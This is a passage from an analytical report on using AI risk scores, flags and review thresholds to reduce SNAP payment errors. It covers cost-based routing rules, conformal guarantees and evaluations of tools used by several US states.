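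Of the 49 jurisdictions (48 states and the District of Columbia), 27 started with an error rate of 6 percent or more in the public records. Risk scores alone brought 25 of them below 6 percent, flags alone brought 19, and the combination brought 26. In the 25 jurisdictions where both risk scores alone and the combination worked, risk scores alone cost a median of about seven times as much, and the combination was cheaper in 22.

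In California, flags alone quickly brought the error rate below 6 percent, while risk scores needed about ten times as much staff time. In Massachusetts, reviewers checked every flagged case and the rate was still above 6 percent. The District of Columbia had to eliminate 57 percent of its error dollars to get below 6 percent, but the combination of flags and risk scores eliminated only 55 percent.

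### Why undisclosed income escapes the flags

The family of four in the earlier example had $1,400 in reported wages but earned $1,900. If a worker misread a pay stub for $1,900, the stub and the database won't match, and a model that reads both can flag the difference. If the other $500 came from a job the family never mentioned, the form, the stub and the calculation will all match, so the file contains nothing to flag.

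Chohlas-Wood used the auditors' cause codes to separate these two kinds of error. He assumed that AI could detect misapplied policies, typing mistakes, arithmetic errors and reported facts that the agency ignored, but not information that the household failed to report or deliberately withheld. Some codes fit neither group well. He counted "incomplete or incorrect information" as detectable, although he acknowledges that some of those errors leave no trace in the file.

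A risk score can still flag such a household, perhaps because its rent is high for its reported income. But the reviewer still has to find the missing job. The simulation assumes she has a 50 percent chance of correcting all the errors in the part she checks, including income missing from the file. That seems high for a 10-minute check, unless she can consult new wage data or call the household. If she can't, both methods that use risk scores would correct fewer errors than in the simulation, and fewer states would get below 6 percent.

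### How much depends on the assumptions

The simulation's assumptions give flags a large advantage. Checking a flag takes 5 minutes, 80 percent of flags are right, and reviewers correct 80 percent of the errors that are rightly flagged, so each corrected error takes 5 ÷ (0.8 × 0.8), or about 8 minutes. An ordinary check takes 10 minutes and corrects an error half the time, so it would take 20 minutes per corrected error if every part checked contained one. The actual time is longer because most parts contain no error.

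Chohlas-Wood changed the assumptions one at a time. This table shows how many of the 27 jurisdictions got below 6 percent:

| Assumption | Flags alone | Risk scores alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 19 | 25 | 26 |
| AI flags 60% of the errors it could detect | 17 | 25 | 25 |
| AI flags all the errors it could detect | 21 | 25 | 27 |
| Reviewers correct 60% of flagged errors | 17 | 25 | 24 |
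| Reviewers correct all flagged errors | 21 | 25 | 27 |
| AI detects only policy, data-entry and calculation errors | 14 | 25 | 25 |
| AI also detects unreported information | 27 | 25 | 27 |
| Ordinary checks succeed 80% or 90% of the time | 19 | 27 | 27 |

Using flags alone depends most on which errors the AI can detect. Combining flags with risk scores is more robust because reviewers also search the unflagged cases, but they don't search the rest of a case once it has a flag. When reviewers corrected only 60 percent of flagged errors, the combination reached fewer jurisdictions than risk scores alone. A version that followed the risk order throughout and also searched the unflagged parts of flagged cases reached all 27, usually at a higher cost.

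The cost advantage varied much more:

| Assumption | Median cost of risk scores alone, compared with both |
|---|---|
| Main version | About 7 times |
| Flag checks take 2.5 minutes | 8.0 times |
| Flag checks take 10 minutes | 4.2 times |
| Ordinary checks take 5 minutes | 3.5 times |
| Ordinary checks take 20 minutes | 14.0 times |
| Ordinary checks succeed 80% of the time | 2.8 times |
| Ordinary checks succeed 90% of the time | 2.5 times |
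| Much better risk scores | 4.0 to 4.7 times |
| Perfect knowledge of which cases have errors | 3.0 times |

The last row is the best argument for flags. Even a reviewer who is certain that a case contains an error still has to find it, and a better risk score doesn't help her do that.

However, Chohlas-Wood never tested what happens when only the share of correct flags changes. If it were 40 percent instead of 80, reviewers would have to check twice as many flags to find the same number of errors. The workload would be the same as if each flag took 10 minutes, so the cost advantage would fall to about fourfold. It could fall further, because each falsely flagged case also loses its ordinary review.

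Chohlas-Wood may also allow too much time for an ordinary check. He cites a state where experienced staff took less than five minutes per case to check both earned and unearned income. His main version allows 20 minutes for the same two parts, and his fastest version allows 10. Halving the time halved the cost advantage, so at that state's speed the advantage might be less than twofold. If, in addition, only 40 percent of flags were right, the two methods could cost about the same. This calculation is rough, and very quick checks may miss more errors, but testing one assumption at a time can't rule out this result.

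The simulation is a good reason to try AI flags, especially since the review costs were generally far below the smallest penalty a state would face. It can't show whether a real system would find 80 percent of the visible errors, and it doesn't measure delays, extra requests for documents or wrongful refusals. Chohlas-Wood recommends first comparing AI flags with human assessments of real case files, then running pilots to see how quickly and accurately reviewers handle the flags.

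### Michigan's AI case reads

Michigan's assistant MiCARA already reads SNAP cases before payment. David Knezek, the health department's chief operating officer, told state senators in March 2026 that it had completed 17,500 reads in three months. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* reports him as saying that the tool caught more than $150,000 in potential errors in about 1,500 case reads. That is about $100 per read. The earlier figure of $9 is based on Blake, who attributes the same sum to all 17,500 reads. Both accounts would be right if the 1,500 were the reads that found a possible error, but the published accounts don't make this clear.

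The $150,000 is a total of potential errors, which matters more than the denominator. If half the flags were false, the tool would have found much less than $150,000 in real errors, and half of the reviewers' checks would have been of correct cases. The total also doesn't show how many errors the tool missed.

The department says that eligibility staff remain responsible for every decision. The tool runs on Google Vertex AI, according to States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). Vertex AI is a platform for building both generative AI and other machine learning systems, so we can't tell from the name what kind of model reads the cases or how it expresses confidence. Knezek described the targeted cases both as those most likely to raise the payment error rate and as those "most likely for fraud", which confuses wrong decisions with dishonesty.

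On July 30 the ACLU of Michigan, a civil liberties group, asked the department for its records on the tool (*Michigan's Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications*, 2026). The group requested test results, known false outputs, and error rates for applicants with limited English or incomplete documents. It also asked how staff handle flags, whether they can see the tool's reasoning, and how many of the cases the tool processed ended in a grant, a denial, or a new benefit amount. None of this information appears to be public, nor does any random audit of unflagged cases.

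Michigan's official error rate can't yet be used to judge whether the tool reduces errors. The rate rose from 9.53 percent in fiscal 2024 to 9.89 percent in fiscal 2025, but the 17,500 reads came after fiscal 2025 ended. Even a lower rate for fiscal 2026 would be hard to credit to the tool, because the state is also paying for other measures to reduce errors. McClallen (2026), in *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate*, lists $10 million for staff and overtime, $6 million for the consulting firm McKinsey and $5 million for an advertising campaign, as well as $12 million for IT.

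Florida's preliminary SNAP error rate rose to 14.61 percent through May 2026, before the state signed its AI contract on September 11. The contract therefore can't explain the rise, although WLRN's *Florida SNAP error rates are on the rise* (2026) suggests that the legislature's effort to reduce errors, which includes $4 million for AI, has had the opposite effect.

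## When should a score send a decision to a person?

An agency should review a decision if the harm that the review is likely to prevent is greater than the cost of the review. If r is the risk score, L the harm done by a wrong decision, e the chance that a reviewer corrects a wrong decision, and c the cost of a review, then the agency should review when

r × L × e > c, or equivalently when r > c ÷ (L × e)

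Suppose a review costs $5 in staff time, an error does $600 of harm ($100 a month for six months, until the household recertifies), and reviewers correct half of the wrong decisions they see. The threshold is 5 ÷ (600 × 0.5), or about 1.7 percent. Reviewing an award with a score of 1 percent prevents $3 of harm on average, less than the $5 cost of the review, while reviewing one with a score of 10 percent prevents $30.

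The threshold is sensitive to all of these figures:

| Assumption changed | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 1.7% |
| The review takes an hour and costs $40 | 13.3% |
| The error does $60 of harm | 16.7% |
| Reviewers correct 80% of wrong decisions | 1.0% |
| Reviewers also spoil 1% of correct decisions, at $600 each | 3.6% |

Lonkar derives the same rule in another form, using the chance that an error remains after review, and points out that review isn't worthwhile at any score if it is expensive enough or reviewers make enough mistakes.

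A threshold of 1.7 percent is very low. In the hypothetical audit of 1,000 decisions used earlier to test calibration, even the lowest-scoring half had an error rate of 3 percent. Reviewing that half would be worth the money on average, but few agencies have the staff to do it.

### Chow's rule and learning to defer

Computer scientists have long studied the similar problem of when a classifier should decline to answer. Under Chow's rule, published in 1970, it should decline if its chance of being wrong is at least the penalty for declining, measured as a fraction of the penalty for an error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the two-class version. If the penalty for declining is 0.2, the classifier answers "yes" when the probability of yes is above 80 percent, "no" when it is below 20 percent, and otherwise declines.

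In the benefits example, a review costs 5/600 as much as an error, so Chow's threshold would be 0.8 percent. The cost rule's threshold is twice as high because it includes the errors that reviewers miss, which Chow's rule leaves out. The cost of declining to predict can also vary between cases, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). A varying cost suits a benefits office, where one file may take five minutes to review and another an hour.

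An agency applying Chow's rule only needs to know which side of the threshold a decision is on, so calibration matters most near the threshold. If awards with a score of 1 percent are wrong 3 percent of the time, the agency will pay awards that it should have reviewed. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites researchers who found that Chow's rule performed poorly when the probabilities were far off, and who proposed a separate threshold for each class.

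*Learning to defer* also models what the person will do with the case. In the original versions (Madras and colleagues, 2018; Mozannar and Sontag, 2020), the software learns simultaneously to make predictions and to choose which cases to hand over. It might keep a risky case if a person is unlikely to do better. An agency can get much of the same benefit from the cost rule by estimating e separately for each kind of error. Either way, the agency needs records of what reviewers found and changed, which most of the SNAP agencies in the case studies didn't keep.

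Most of this research also assumes one model, one person and a rule learned once from old records, according to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026). A benefits office needs a rule that allows for many reviewers with limited hours.

### When staff can review only 5 percent

Suppose an office drafts 1,000 awards a week and can review 50. It should rank them by expected benefit, r × L × e, and review the top 50. Ranking by risk alone can put them in the wrong order:

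| | Risk | Harm of an error | Chance of correction | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Award A | 15% | $600 | 50% | $45.00 |
| Award B | 40% | $60 | 80% | $19.20 |

Reviewing award A prevents more than twice as much harm as reviewing award B, even though award B is more likely to be wrong and its error is easier to fix.

If the office can review only fifty awards, the threshold depends on the expected benefit of reviewing the fiftieth award in the queue. If that benefit is $30, the office reviews only awards where the expected benefit is at least $30, even though a review costs $5. For a $600 error that reviewers correct half the time, this raises the error-risk threshold from 1.7 to 10 percent. The director can also use the $30 figure to estimate the value of more staff, since reviewing each of the next awards in the queue would prevent nearly $30 of expected harm for $5.

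If some reviews take much longer than others, the office should rank them by expected benefit per minute. Suppose award A takes an hour to review and award B takes 10 minutes. Reviewing award A then prevents an expected $0.75 of harm per minute and reviewing award B prevents $1.92, so award B should come first.

If a model can both approve and refuse applications, the agency needs two thresholds. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) describes a system that automatically refuses applications below the lower threshold, approves those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a person. The agency chooses a review budget, and the software searches for the best pair of thresholds within it. To get the most decisions right, the agency should review the applications whose probability of being eligible is closest to 50 percent,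 because those have the highest risk of error.

The researchers simulated 10,000 decisions, with half of the scores bunched near 0 and half near 1. They measured success by F1, which combines precision and sensitivity and equals 1 if there are no errors. Without any review, the scores would give an F1 of about 0.88. Reviewing 20 percent of the decisions gave about 0.93, which means it removed about 40 percent of the errors, and further reviews added less and less.

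That result assumes calibrated scores and reviewers who never make a mistake. If reviewers corrected only half of the errors they saw, the F1 would be about 0.91. Muric and Minton also applied the method to a real record-matching system and got an F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3 percent of the pairs reviewed. But they had no correct answers to compare with, so they calculated the F1 from the system's own scores, and an overconfident system would have got an F1 as high or higher.

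### How many errors are left

To see what more review would achieve, an agency can plot the error rate among automatic decisions against the share of decisions it makes automatically. Researchers call this a *risk-coverage curve*. The table below gives points on the curve for the same invented audit of 1,000 decisions, of which 100 were wrong. The agency reviews the decisions with the highest scores first, and reviewers correct half of the errors they see.

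| Decided automatically | Errors among automatic decisions | Error rate among automatic decisions | Error rate among all decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 95% | 77 | 8.1% | 8.9% |
| 85% | 52 | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| 70% | 31 | 4.4% | 6.6% |
| 50% | 15 | 3.0% | 5.8% |
| 0% | 0 | – | 5.0% |

The first 50 reviews cover 23 wrong decisions, while the last 500 cover only 15. When the agency reviews half of its decisions, the error rate among the automatic ones falls from 10 to 3 percent, but 5.8 percent of all the decisions households receive are still wrong because the reviewers miss many errors. *READY or Not* (2026) therefore treats human review as part of the system an organisation has to evaluate.

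A supplier that claims 99 percent accuracy on automatic decisions should also say how many decisions those are. Almost any tool can reach 99 percent if it leaves all but the easiest cases to staff. The curve showing the error rate of automatic decisions against the share reviewed also has to come from audited cases, because that rate doesn't always fall as an agency reviews more. If a score rates a common kind of error as very safe, reviewing more of the high-scoring decisions can raise the error rate among the rest.

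### What statistical guarantees cover

*Selective classification* is the general name for letting a model answer some cases and abstain on the rest, usually with a limit on the error rate among the answers. *Conformal risk control* is a way to choose a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose the agency wants no more than 4 percent of all its decisions to be both automatic and wrong. It can use the 1,000 random audits as follows:

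1. For each possible threshold, count the audited decisions that were wrong and scored below it.
2. Add one to the count, and divide by the number of audits plus one.
3. Choose the highest threshold that gives a result of 4 percent or less.

A threshold of 10 percent gives (31 + 1) ÷ 1,001, or 3.2 percent, and a threshold of 20 percent gives 5.3 percent. The agency should choose the lower of the two thresholds, which lets it decide 70 percent of cases automatically.

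The guarantee limits errors to 4 percent of all decisions, including those that went to a person. It is easy to misread as a limit on the error rate among automatic decisions. That rate was 4.4 percent (31 of 700), but the guarantee still holds. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points out that standard conformal risk control offers no stronger guarantee.

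*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) provides methods for limiting either the total risk from automatic decisions or the average risk per automatic decision. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions and sets the limit at 2 percent. A limit on the total allows 200 automatic errors, even if the agency automates only 1,000 decisions and gets a fifth of them wrong. A limit on the average would allow only 20 errors among those 1,000. Limiting the total suits an agency with a fixed budget for losses, but limiting the average is better for households, since each wants to know how risky an automatic decision is. Both methods can also limit the size of errors in dollars, up to a chosen maximum.

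These guarantees hold even if the score isn't calibrated. A poor score only reduces the number of decisions the agency can automate. But the guarantees require *exchangeability*, which roughly means that the audited decisions and the new ones could have arrived in any order. A new rule, a broken wage feed, or a set of audits that contains only suspicious cases violates this assumption. Bai and Jin have a version for when the mix of cases changes but the risk of each case doesn't, though it wouldn't help with a new kind of error. The guarantees also don't cover the cases sent to a person, which *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) leaves to a fallback such as human review.

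A method can also meet its average target while failing on the cases that matter most. In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) tested conformal methods on 15 datasets in which one outcome was less common than the other, including fraud and loan defaults. The standard method gives a set of possible answers that should contain the true one at a chosen rate, for example 90 percent of the time. It could meet this target overall while including the true answer for less than 1 percent of the rare cases. An agency that gets 10 percent of its decisions wrong could likewise meet a 90 percent target by labeling every decision correct, which would catch none of the errors.

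Setting a separate threshold for each outcome raised coverage of the rare cases by an average of 62 percentage points. However, *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports that for language models answering science questions, separate thresholds for each group cut violations of the risk limit from 9–11 percent to zero but also lowered the share of questions answered by 22 to 37 percentage points. In a benefits office, the additional unanswered cases would go to reviewers.

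### Harm that dollars don't measure

So far we have measured the harm of an error in dollars, which is convenient but often wrong. Suppose one household receives $200 a month too much and another, entitled to $200 a month, receives nothing. The errors are the same size, but the second household may go without food, and a later back payment won't replace the missed meals. The payment error rate leaves out wrongful refusals, so a state that cared only about that rate would give the second error no weight.

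Overpayments can hurt households too. Thorn and colleagues note that a state that later finds an overpayment will claim the money back, which can cause hardship for people already short of food. When a household is underpaid, the state restores up to 12 months of benefits if it finds the error; otherwise the household never gets the money.

An agency can put some of this into the cost rule by giving different errors different weights. If it counts a dollar wrongly refused as three dollars, a $600 refusal counts as $1,800, and the threshold for reviewing it falls from 1.7 to 0.6 percent. Choosing the weight is a political judgement about how bad it is to leave a family without food compared with overspending public money. No dataset can settle that judgement, and the agency should publish the weight so that people can dispute it.

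### Mandatory triggers

Weights still allow the agency to skip a refusal if its score is low enough. A *mandatory trigger* doesn't. It sends a decision to a person whatever its score, and agencies might want one in four situations:

- **Adverse decisions**, such as refusing an application or closing a case. The law may require a person for some of these anyway.
- **Irreversible decisions**, such as a permit to demolish a building. An appeal can't undo the demolition.
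- **Unusual cases**, because a score based on past cases is a guess if there were none like this one. Singh and colleagues send a case to a person if it fits neither the correct nor the incorrect answer well.
- **Failed processing**, such as a missing document, an arithmetic check that doesn't add up or a computer that timed out. Lonkar recommends that such cases go to review or quarantine instead of passing through automatically.

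The main objection to mandatory triggers is that they can send reviewers more cases than they can handle. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a month, refuses 1,500 applications and can do 500 reviews. If a person had to review every refusal, the agency would need three times its current review staff, and nobody would be left to check the riskiest awards.

Something similar happened in Utah. The state's tool flagged every case with income from any source or any of several other features. The system held each flagged benefit for 24 hours so that a central team could check it, but the team rarely got to a case in time, and the benefit went out unreviewed when the hold expired. If the team later found an error, the state corrected the payment the following month. Utah dropped the hold in 2024.

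Too many triggers can also make reviews worse. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a person whose performance changes as work accumulates, and sets upper and lower limits on how much the system hands over. If an office doubles its reviews from 500 to 1,000 and hurried reviewers catch 25 percent of errors instead of 50, it corrects no more errors than before, and probably fewer, since the added cases are usually less risky.

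The objection is strong against broad triggers but much weaker against narrow ones. An agency could send a person every refusal that rests only on an unconfirmed data match, and use the cost rule, with its higher weight, for the rest. Before adopting any trigger, the agency should work out how many of last year's cases it would have caught and how many hours it would have taken to review them. If current staff don't have those hours, the agency needs to hire more people or narrow the trigger.

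### New workers, new rules and new models

Some decisions should be reviewed because nobody yet knows how reliable their source is. For this reason, many Wisconsin agencies review all of a new worker's cases until at least 85 percent are correct. Supervisors can set the state's software to hold those cases before payment.

The rule needs a minimum number of cases. A worker who gets only 70 percent of cases right has an 11 percent chance of getting at least 17 out of 20 (85 percent) right by luck. With 60 cases, the chance of reaching 85 percent is less than 1 percent. A supervisor who recalculates the percentage after every case is more likely to see the worker reach 85 percent by luck at some point, so it is better to fix the number of cases in advance.

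The same idea applies to a new rule or model version, but the standard should be higher because a faulty model repeats its mistake across the whole state until somebody changes it, while a weak worker affects one caseload and can learn from corrections. An agency might review every affected decision until a random sample of 300 contains no more than eight errors, which puts the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the error rate just below 5 percent.

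Lonkar would treat even a small change to the model, its instructions, the document reader, the validation checks or the review threshold as a new version and test the system again, since any of these can change the outcome. The new version would first run in *shadow mode*, where it drafts decisions that nobody uses. It would then assist staff, and later decide a narrow group of low-risk cases before taking on more. The agency should keep the last version that passed so that it can revert if needed.

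### Deadlines

Waiting for a review can harm a household, and it uses up time the state has to make a SNAP decision, which is 30 days, or seven in urgent cases. If 60 flagged cases arrive each day and supervisors can review 50, the backlog after 20 working days is 200 cases. Each new case then waits four working days unless supervisors review it ahead of others.

So the cost of a review depends on how busy the reviewers are, as it does in the model of an expert queue in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026). If the agency values each day of delay at $10, a four-day wait raises the cost of a review from $5 to $45. For a $600 error that reviewers correct half the time, the threshold rises from 1.7 to 15 percent. The agency should therefore hold fewer awards when the queue is long.

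Rhode Island lets local offices limit the number of cases selected each day based on how many supervisors are available. Wisconsin's earlier checklist relied on email, and cases sometimes sat in the inbox of someone who was out of the office. The state's software now alerts a reviewer when a case has waited too long.

An agency also has to decide in advance what happens if nobody reviews a case in time. For a draft award, it is usually better to pay on time and check afterwards, because the household needs the food, even if it may later have to repay some of the money. Issuing a draft refusal without review would be dangerous, because the household would lose its benefit without the check that the agency considered necessary. Draft refusals should therefore move to the front of the queue well before the deadline.

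### Pausing a whole class of decisions

If a wage data feed breaks or a programmer misreads a new rule, hundreds of decisions can go wrong for the same reason while their individual scores stay low, so reviewing the highest-scoring decisions won't catch them. The agency has to stop automating the affected class of decisions until it finds the cause.

An agency can use random audits to decide when to pause automatic decisions for a class of cases. Suppose 3 percent of automatic decisions for self-employed households are normally wrong. The agency audits a random sample of 100 recent decisions and pauses automatic decisions for these households if it finds eight or more errors. If the error rate is still 3 percent, the agency will pause them unnecessarily about 1 percent of the time. If the rate has risen to 12 percent, it will pause them more than 90 percent of the time.

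Few agencies can audit 100 decisions of every class each month, and auditing only 10 of each would reveal little. A sensible alternative is to watch for warning signs that are easier to monitor, such as a sudden change in average scores or a rise in complaints, and then audit many decisions in the affected class. Lonkar recommends this order because a change in the data is a reason to take a sample but doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen.

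A stricter agency would pause automatic decisions in a class whenever it could no longer show that the class was safe. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) uses randomly chosen cases to calculate an upper limit on the error rate of recent automatic decisions. The limit remains valid even if the agency checks it after every audit. But upper limits are high when there are few audits. With three errors in 100 audits, an ordinary 95 percent upper limit is 7.6 percent, so an agency that required a limit below 5 percent would pause the class even if its true error rate was 3 percent. This is reasonable for refusals but would be expensive for small adjustments to an award.

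During a pause, the agency still needs a way to handle the drafts. If the fault is in the model, the quickest option is to return to the last version that passed its tests. If the fault is in the data, staff may have to decide the cases themselves, so the agency should define each class narrowly enough that they can handle the workload. The agency also needs to recheck decisions issued before the pause, starting with the refusals.

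### A routing policy

The policy below is for an imaginary agency that makes 10,000 decisions a month and can review 500 of them, or 5 percent. The agency applies the first row that fits a case, except that it can select any case for a random audit. A real agency would have to replace these illustrative numbers with its own.

| Situation | What the agency does | Reviews a month |
|---|---|---|
| The class is paused | Return to the last version that passed, or have staff decide. Recheck recent decisions. | Temporary team |
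| A new rule affects the case | Review every affected case until 300 random ones contain no more than eight errors. | Temporary team |
| A document is missing, a check couldn't run, or the case is unlike past ones | Send it to a person. | 50 |
| The draft is irreversible, or is a refusal based only on an unconfirmed data match | Send it to a person before anything takes effect. | 150 |
| The worker is new | Review every case until at least 51 of 60 are correct. | 50 |
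| Any other draft | Rank by expected benefit per minute, counting wrongly refused dollars three times. Review from the top, and issue the rest. | 150 |
| Random audit | Choose cases by chance, whatever their score. | 100 |
| A warning sign appears in one class | Audit 100 of its recent automatic decisions. Pause the class if eight or more are wrong. | 100 extra, when needed |
| A deadline is two days away | Issue an award and review it afterwards. Move a refusal to the front of the queue. | No extra |

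## Do risk scores find the errors in practice?

Few agencies have published evidence that their tools find incorrect decisions. Eighteen SNAP agencies have used a tool to sort cases by risk, but Thorn and colleagues could test the flags only in Kansas, Missouri and Rhode Island. The other agencies either let local offices change the criteria or described the criteria in too little detail to reproduce. All three tested tools use fixed rules that either flag a case or don't, so the tests can't show how well a calibrated probability would do.

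### Three tools tested on past cases

The researchers used each state's QC records from the fiscal year before it introduced its tool to work out which cases the tool would have flagged. Auditors had already identified which cases contained payment errors, so the researchers could count how many of the flagged cases had errors.

Kansas's original checklist flagged households of three or four people with a benefit of at least $400 a month and more than $400 a month in earnings or child support. Missouri's tool flags households that earn more than $200 and receive at least $200 in benefits. Rhode Island's tool flags households with any of six features: five or more members, more than $1,400 a month in earnings, more than $1,500 in unearned income, self-employment income, rental income, or a benefit above $200.

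| | Kansas | Missouri | Rhode Island |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with an error | 81 | 332 | 470 |
| Of these, flagged | 13 | 107 | 406 |
| Cases without an error | 878 | 537 | 514 |
| Of these, flagged | 44 | 50 | 483 |
| Share of all cases flagged | 6% | 18% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 16% | 32% | 86% |
| Specificity | 95% | 91% | 6% |
| Base rate | 8% | 38% | 48% |
| Precision | 23% | 68% | 46% |
| Error rate among unflagged cases | 8% | 32% | 67% |

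A tool beats choosing cases at random if its precision (the share of flagged cases that are wrong) exceeds the base rate (the share of all cases that are wrong). In Kansas, flagged cases were wrong 2.7 times as often as cases overall, and in Missouri 1.8 times as often. In Rhode Island, flagged cases were wrong slightly less often than average. Rhode Island's tool flagged 889 of 984 cases and caught 406 errors, while 889 cases chosen at random would have contained about 425. Two-thirds of the cases it did not flag were wrong, and the difference in error rates between flagged and unflagged cases is far too large to be due to chance.

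Rhode Island's tool has high sensitivity, but its sensitivity is lower than the share of cases it flags. A state that flagged every case would have a sensitivity of 100 percent, so high sensitivity is only impressive if it is well above the share of cases flagged. Thorn and colleagues view the tool more favorably, citing its high sensitivity. They consider it more likely than the other two to improve the payment error rate, although they add that it places a heavy burden on reviewers.

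Rhode Island's flags might look better in a test that counted only errors above the tolerance, but Thorn and colleagues didn't run one. Their test counted errors of any size. The tool flags any benefit above $200, so the households it doesn't flag all have small benefits. Digital Government Hub found in national data that errors in low-benefit households tend to be too small to count toward the official rate.

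The Better Government Lab's boosted-tree model gives a wrong decision a higher risk score than a correct one about 77 percent of the time in a typical high-error state. If ties count as half, Kansas's checklist does so 56 percent of the time, Missouri's tool 61 percent and Rhode Island's 46 percent. The comparison is rough because the model covers different years and states and predicts only errors above the tolerance. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that states with a simple checklist could do much better with the data they already hold.

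### Why a precise tool can miss most errors

About two-thirds of Missouri's flags were right, yet the tool missed 225 of the 332 errors. Both can be true because sensitivity also depends on how many cases the tool flags:

sensitivity = precision × (cases flagged ÷ cases with an error)

Missouri's flags covered 0.68 × (157 ÷ 332), or 32 percent, of its errors. Even if all 157 flags had been right, they could have covered no more than 47 percent. Kansas flagged 57 cases and had 81 errors, so its flags could have covered at most 70 percent. When Kansas later raised its benefit criterion from $400 to $600 to reduce the workload, it also gave up some of that coverage, because a stricter rule cannot catch more errors than a looser one on the same cases.

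The error rate among unflagged cases shows what a state would gain from reviewing more of them. In Missouri, 100 unflagged cases chosen at random would contain about 32 errors, nearly half as many as 100 flagged cases. In Kansas, they would contain seven or eight. Missouri therefore mainly needed more reviewers, while Kansas needed a better way to choose which cases to review.

### What the three tests leave out

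The Kansas records date from about 2011. Thorn and colleagues excluded data from before fiscal 2015 from their analysis of error rates because of problems with the QC data, so the Kansas test uses records that they didn't trust for that analysis. If reviewers in those years found reasons not to count errors, as consultants taught some states to do, the true base rate was higher than 8 percent and some of the flags counted as false may have been correct.

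The other two tests use newer records, but policy changed during or soon after the years they cover. Missouri's records come from fiscal 2019, before the pandemic. By the time the state introduced its tool in August 2020, it was paying emergency benefits and had suspended the time limits for adults without dependents, and its average caseload had grown by 14 percent. Rhode Island's records come from fiscal 2023, when emergency benefits and the suspension of time limits both ended. The public data also don't list rental income separately, so a household whose only warning sign was a lodger's rent counts as unflagged.

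Leakage could also make the tools look better than they are. The Kansas and Missouri tools both look for earnings, and the QC file may include earnings that only the auditor discovered. If it does, the test would count hidden jobs as caught even though the tools could not have detected them in actual use.

A flag also can't lead to a correction unless someone reviews the case. Rhode Island's supervisors review only as many flagged cases as they have time for before the deadline. Since 90 percent of cases are flagged, and flagged cases are no more likely to contain errors than cases overall, the supervisors would find about as many errors by picking cases at random, unless they have another way to prioritize the flags.

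### Did Minnesota's error rate fall?

Thorn and colleagues also looked for an effect on payment error rates. Because of gaps in the QC data, they could study only one state, Minnesota, which used its tool from January 2016 through December 2019. The state didn't describe the tool in enough detail for the researchers to test its flags, so nobody outside the state knows whether the flags pointed to wrong decisions.

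The researchers began with a *run chart*, which plots a rate over time to show long runs on either side of the median. They decided in advance that eight consecutive quarters below the median would count as a success. Minnesota had three. Its rate in those quarters averaged about 2 percentage points below the median of 10.24 percent, but it had also risen and fallen before the tool was introduced, and a more lasting rise began in fiscal 2018. Three in a row is also weak evidence. In 12 coin tosses, one for each quarter after the launch, a run of at least three heads occurs 58 percent of the time and a run of at least eight about 1 percent of the time, so the researchers' test was strict.

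A run chart can't separate the tool's effect from other factors that were raising error rates, so the researchers used *difference-in-differences*, which compares one state's change with the change elsewhere. If Minnesota's rate had risen by 1 percentage point while rates rose by 2.4 points in places without a tool, the estimated effect would be a reduction of 1.4 points. The researchers compared Minnesota with Arizona, New York, North Dakota, South Dakota, Guam and the US Virgin Islands. They estimated that the tool lowered Minnesota's quarterly rate by 1.37 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.94 to 1.80), or about an eighth of the state's average rate.

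The narrow interval is misleading, and the researchers caution against treating the result as a true effect. The method assumes that, without the tool, Minnesota's rate would have moved in parallel with the others. Their tests decisively rejected that assumption, even with only a few quarters of data from before the launch. The effect stops being statistically significant if the trends after the launch could differ by more than 40 percent of the largest difference before it. When the researchers used annual rates, which determine penalties, the estimate changed sign to an increase of 0.54 points, with an interval from −0.21 to 1.29. That version had only 35 observations, so it doesn't show that the tool did harm, but it doesn't support the claim that the tool helped.

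A more serious problem is that only one state had a tool. The tool's estimated effect therefore includes the effects of anything else that happened in Minnesota after January 2016, such as a new training programme or a change in staffing. If no tool had any effect and each of the seven agencies was equally likely to have the largest relative fall, Minnesota would still have the largest one time in seven by chance, and more quarterly data would not make that probability much smaller. States also tend to adopt tools when their rates are high (ten of the 15 current users gave that as a reason), and unusually high rates often fall on their own.

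So the Minnesota result does not show whether the tool is useful. A state could learn much more by introducing its next tool in randomly chosen offices first and comparing those offices with the rest.

### What Wisconsin's reviewers found

Wisconsin is unusual because it records what happens after its electronic tool flags a case. The tool flagged 18,109 cases between April 2022 and December 2024, or about 550 a month. Reviewers found at least one error in 4,541 of them (25 percent) and fixed it before the state issued the benefit.

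These are *case errors*, meaning any mistake in the file, even one that doesn't affect the benefit, such as a mistyped street name. The share of flagged cases with a wrong benefit was therefore probably well below 25 percent. Some local agencies also send every case from a new worker through the tool. New workers presumably make more mistakes, so part of the 25 percent may have little to do with the tool's criteria.

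The dollar figures are more useful. The state estimates that the reviews prevented about $400,000 in overpayments and corrected about $300,000 in underpayments, which together come to $39 per flagged case. At the $40 an hour Chohlas-Wood assumed in his simulation, an hour-long review would cost about as much as it corrected, while a 10-minute review would correct nearly six times its cost. The return would be higher if the estimates count only one month of each error.

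More than two-fifths of the money went to households that would otherwise have received too little. An agency that wants only to recover overpayments would miss this benefit.

Wisconsin can't show how many errors went unflagged. Its criteria are worthless if 25 percent of unflagged cases also contain a mistake, but very good if only 5 percent do. The state also can't cite a lower payment error rate as proof, because that rate has been below 6 percent since fiscal 2019, three years before the electronic tool was launched, and local agencies are no longer required to use the tool.

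### Nevada's early figures

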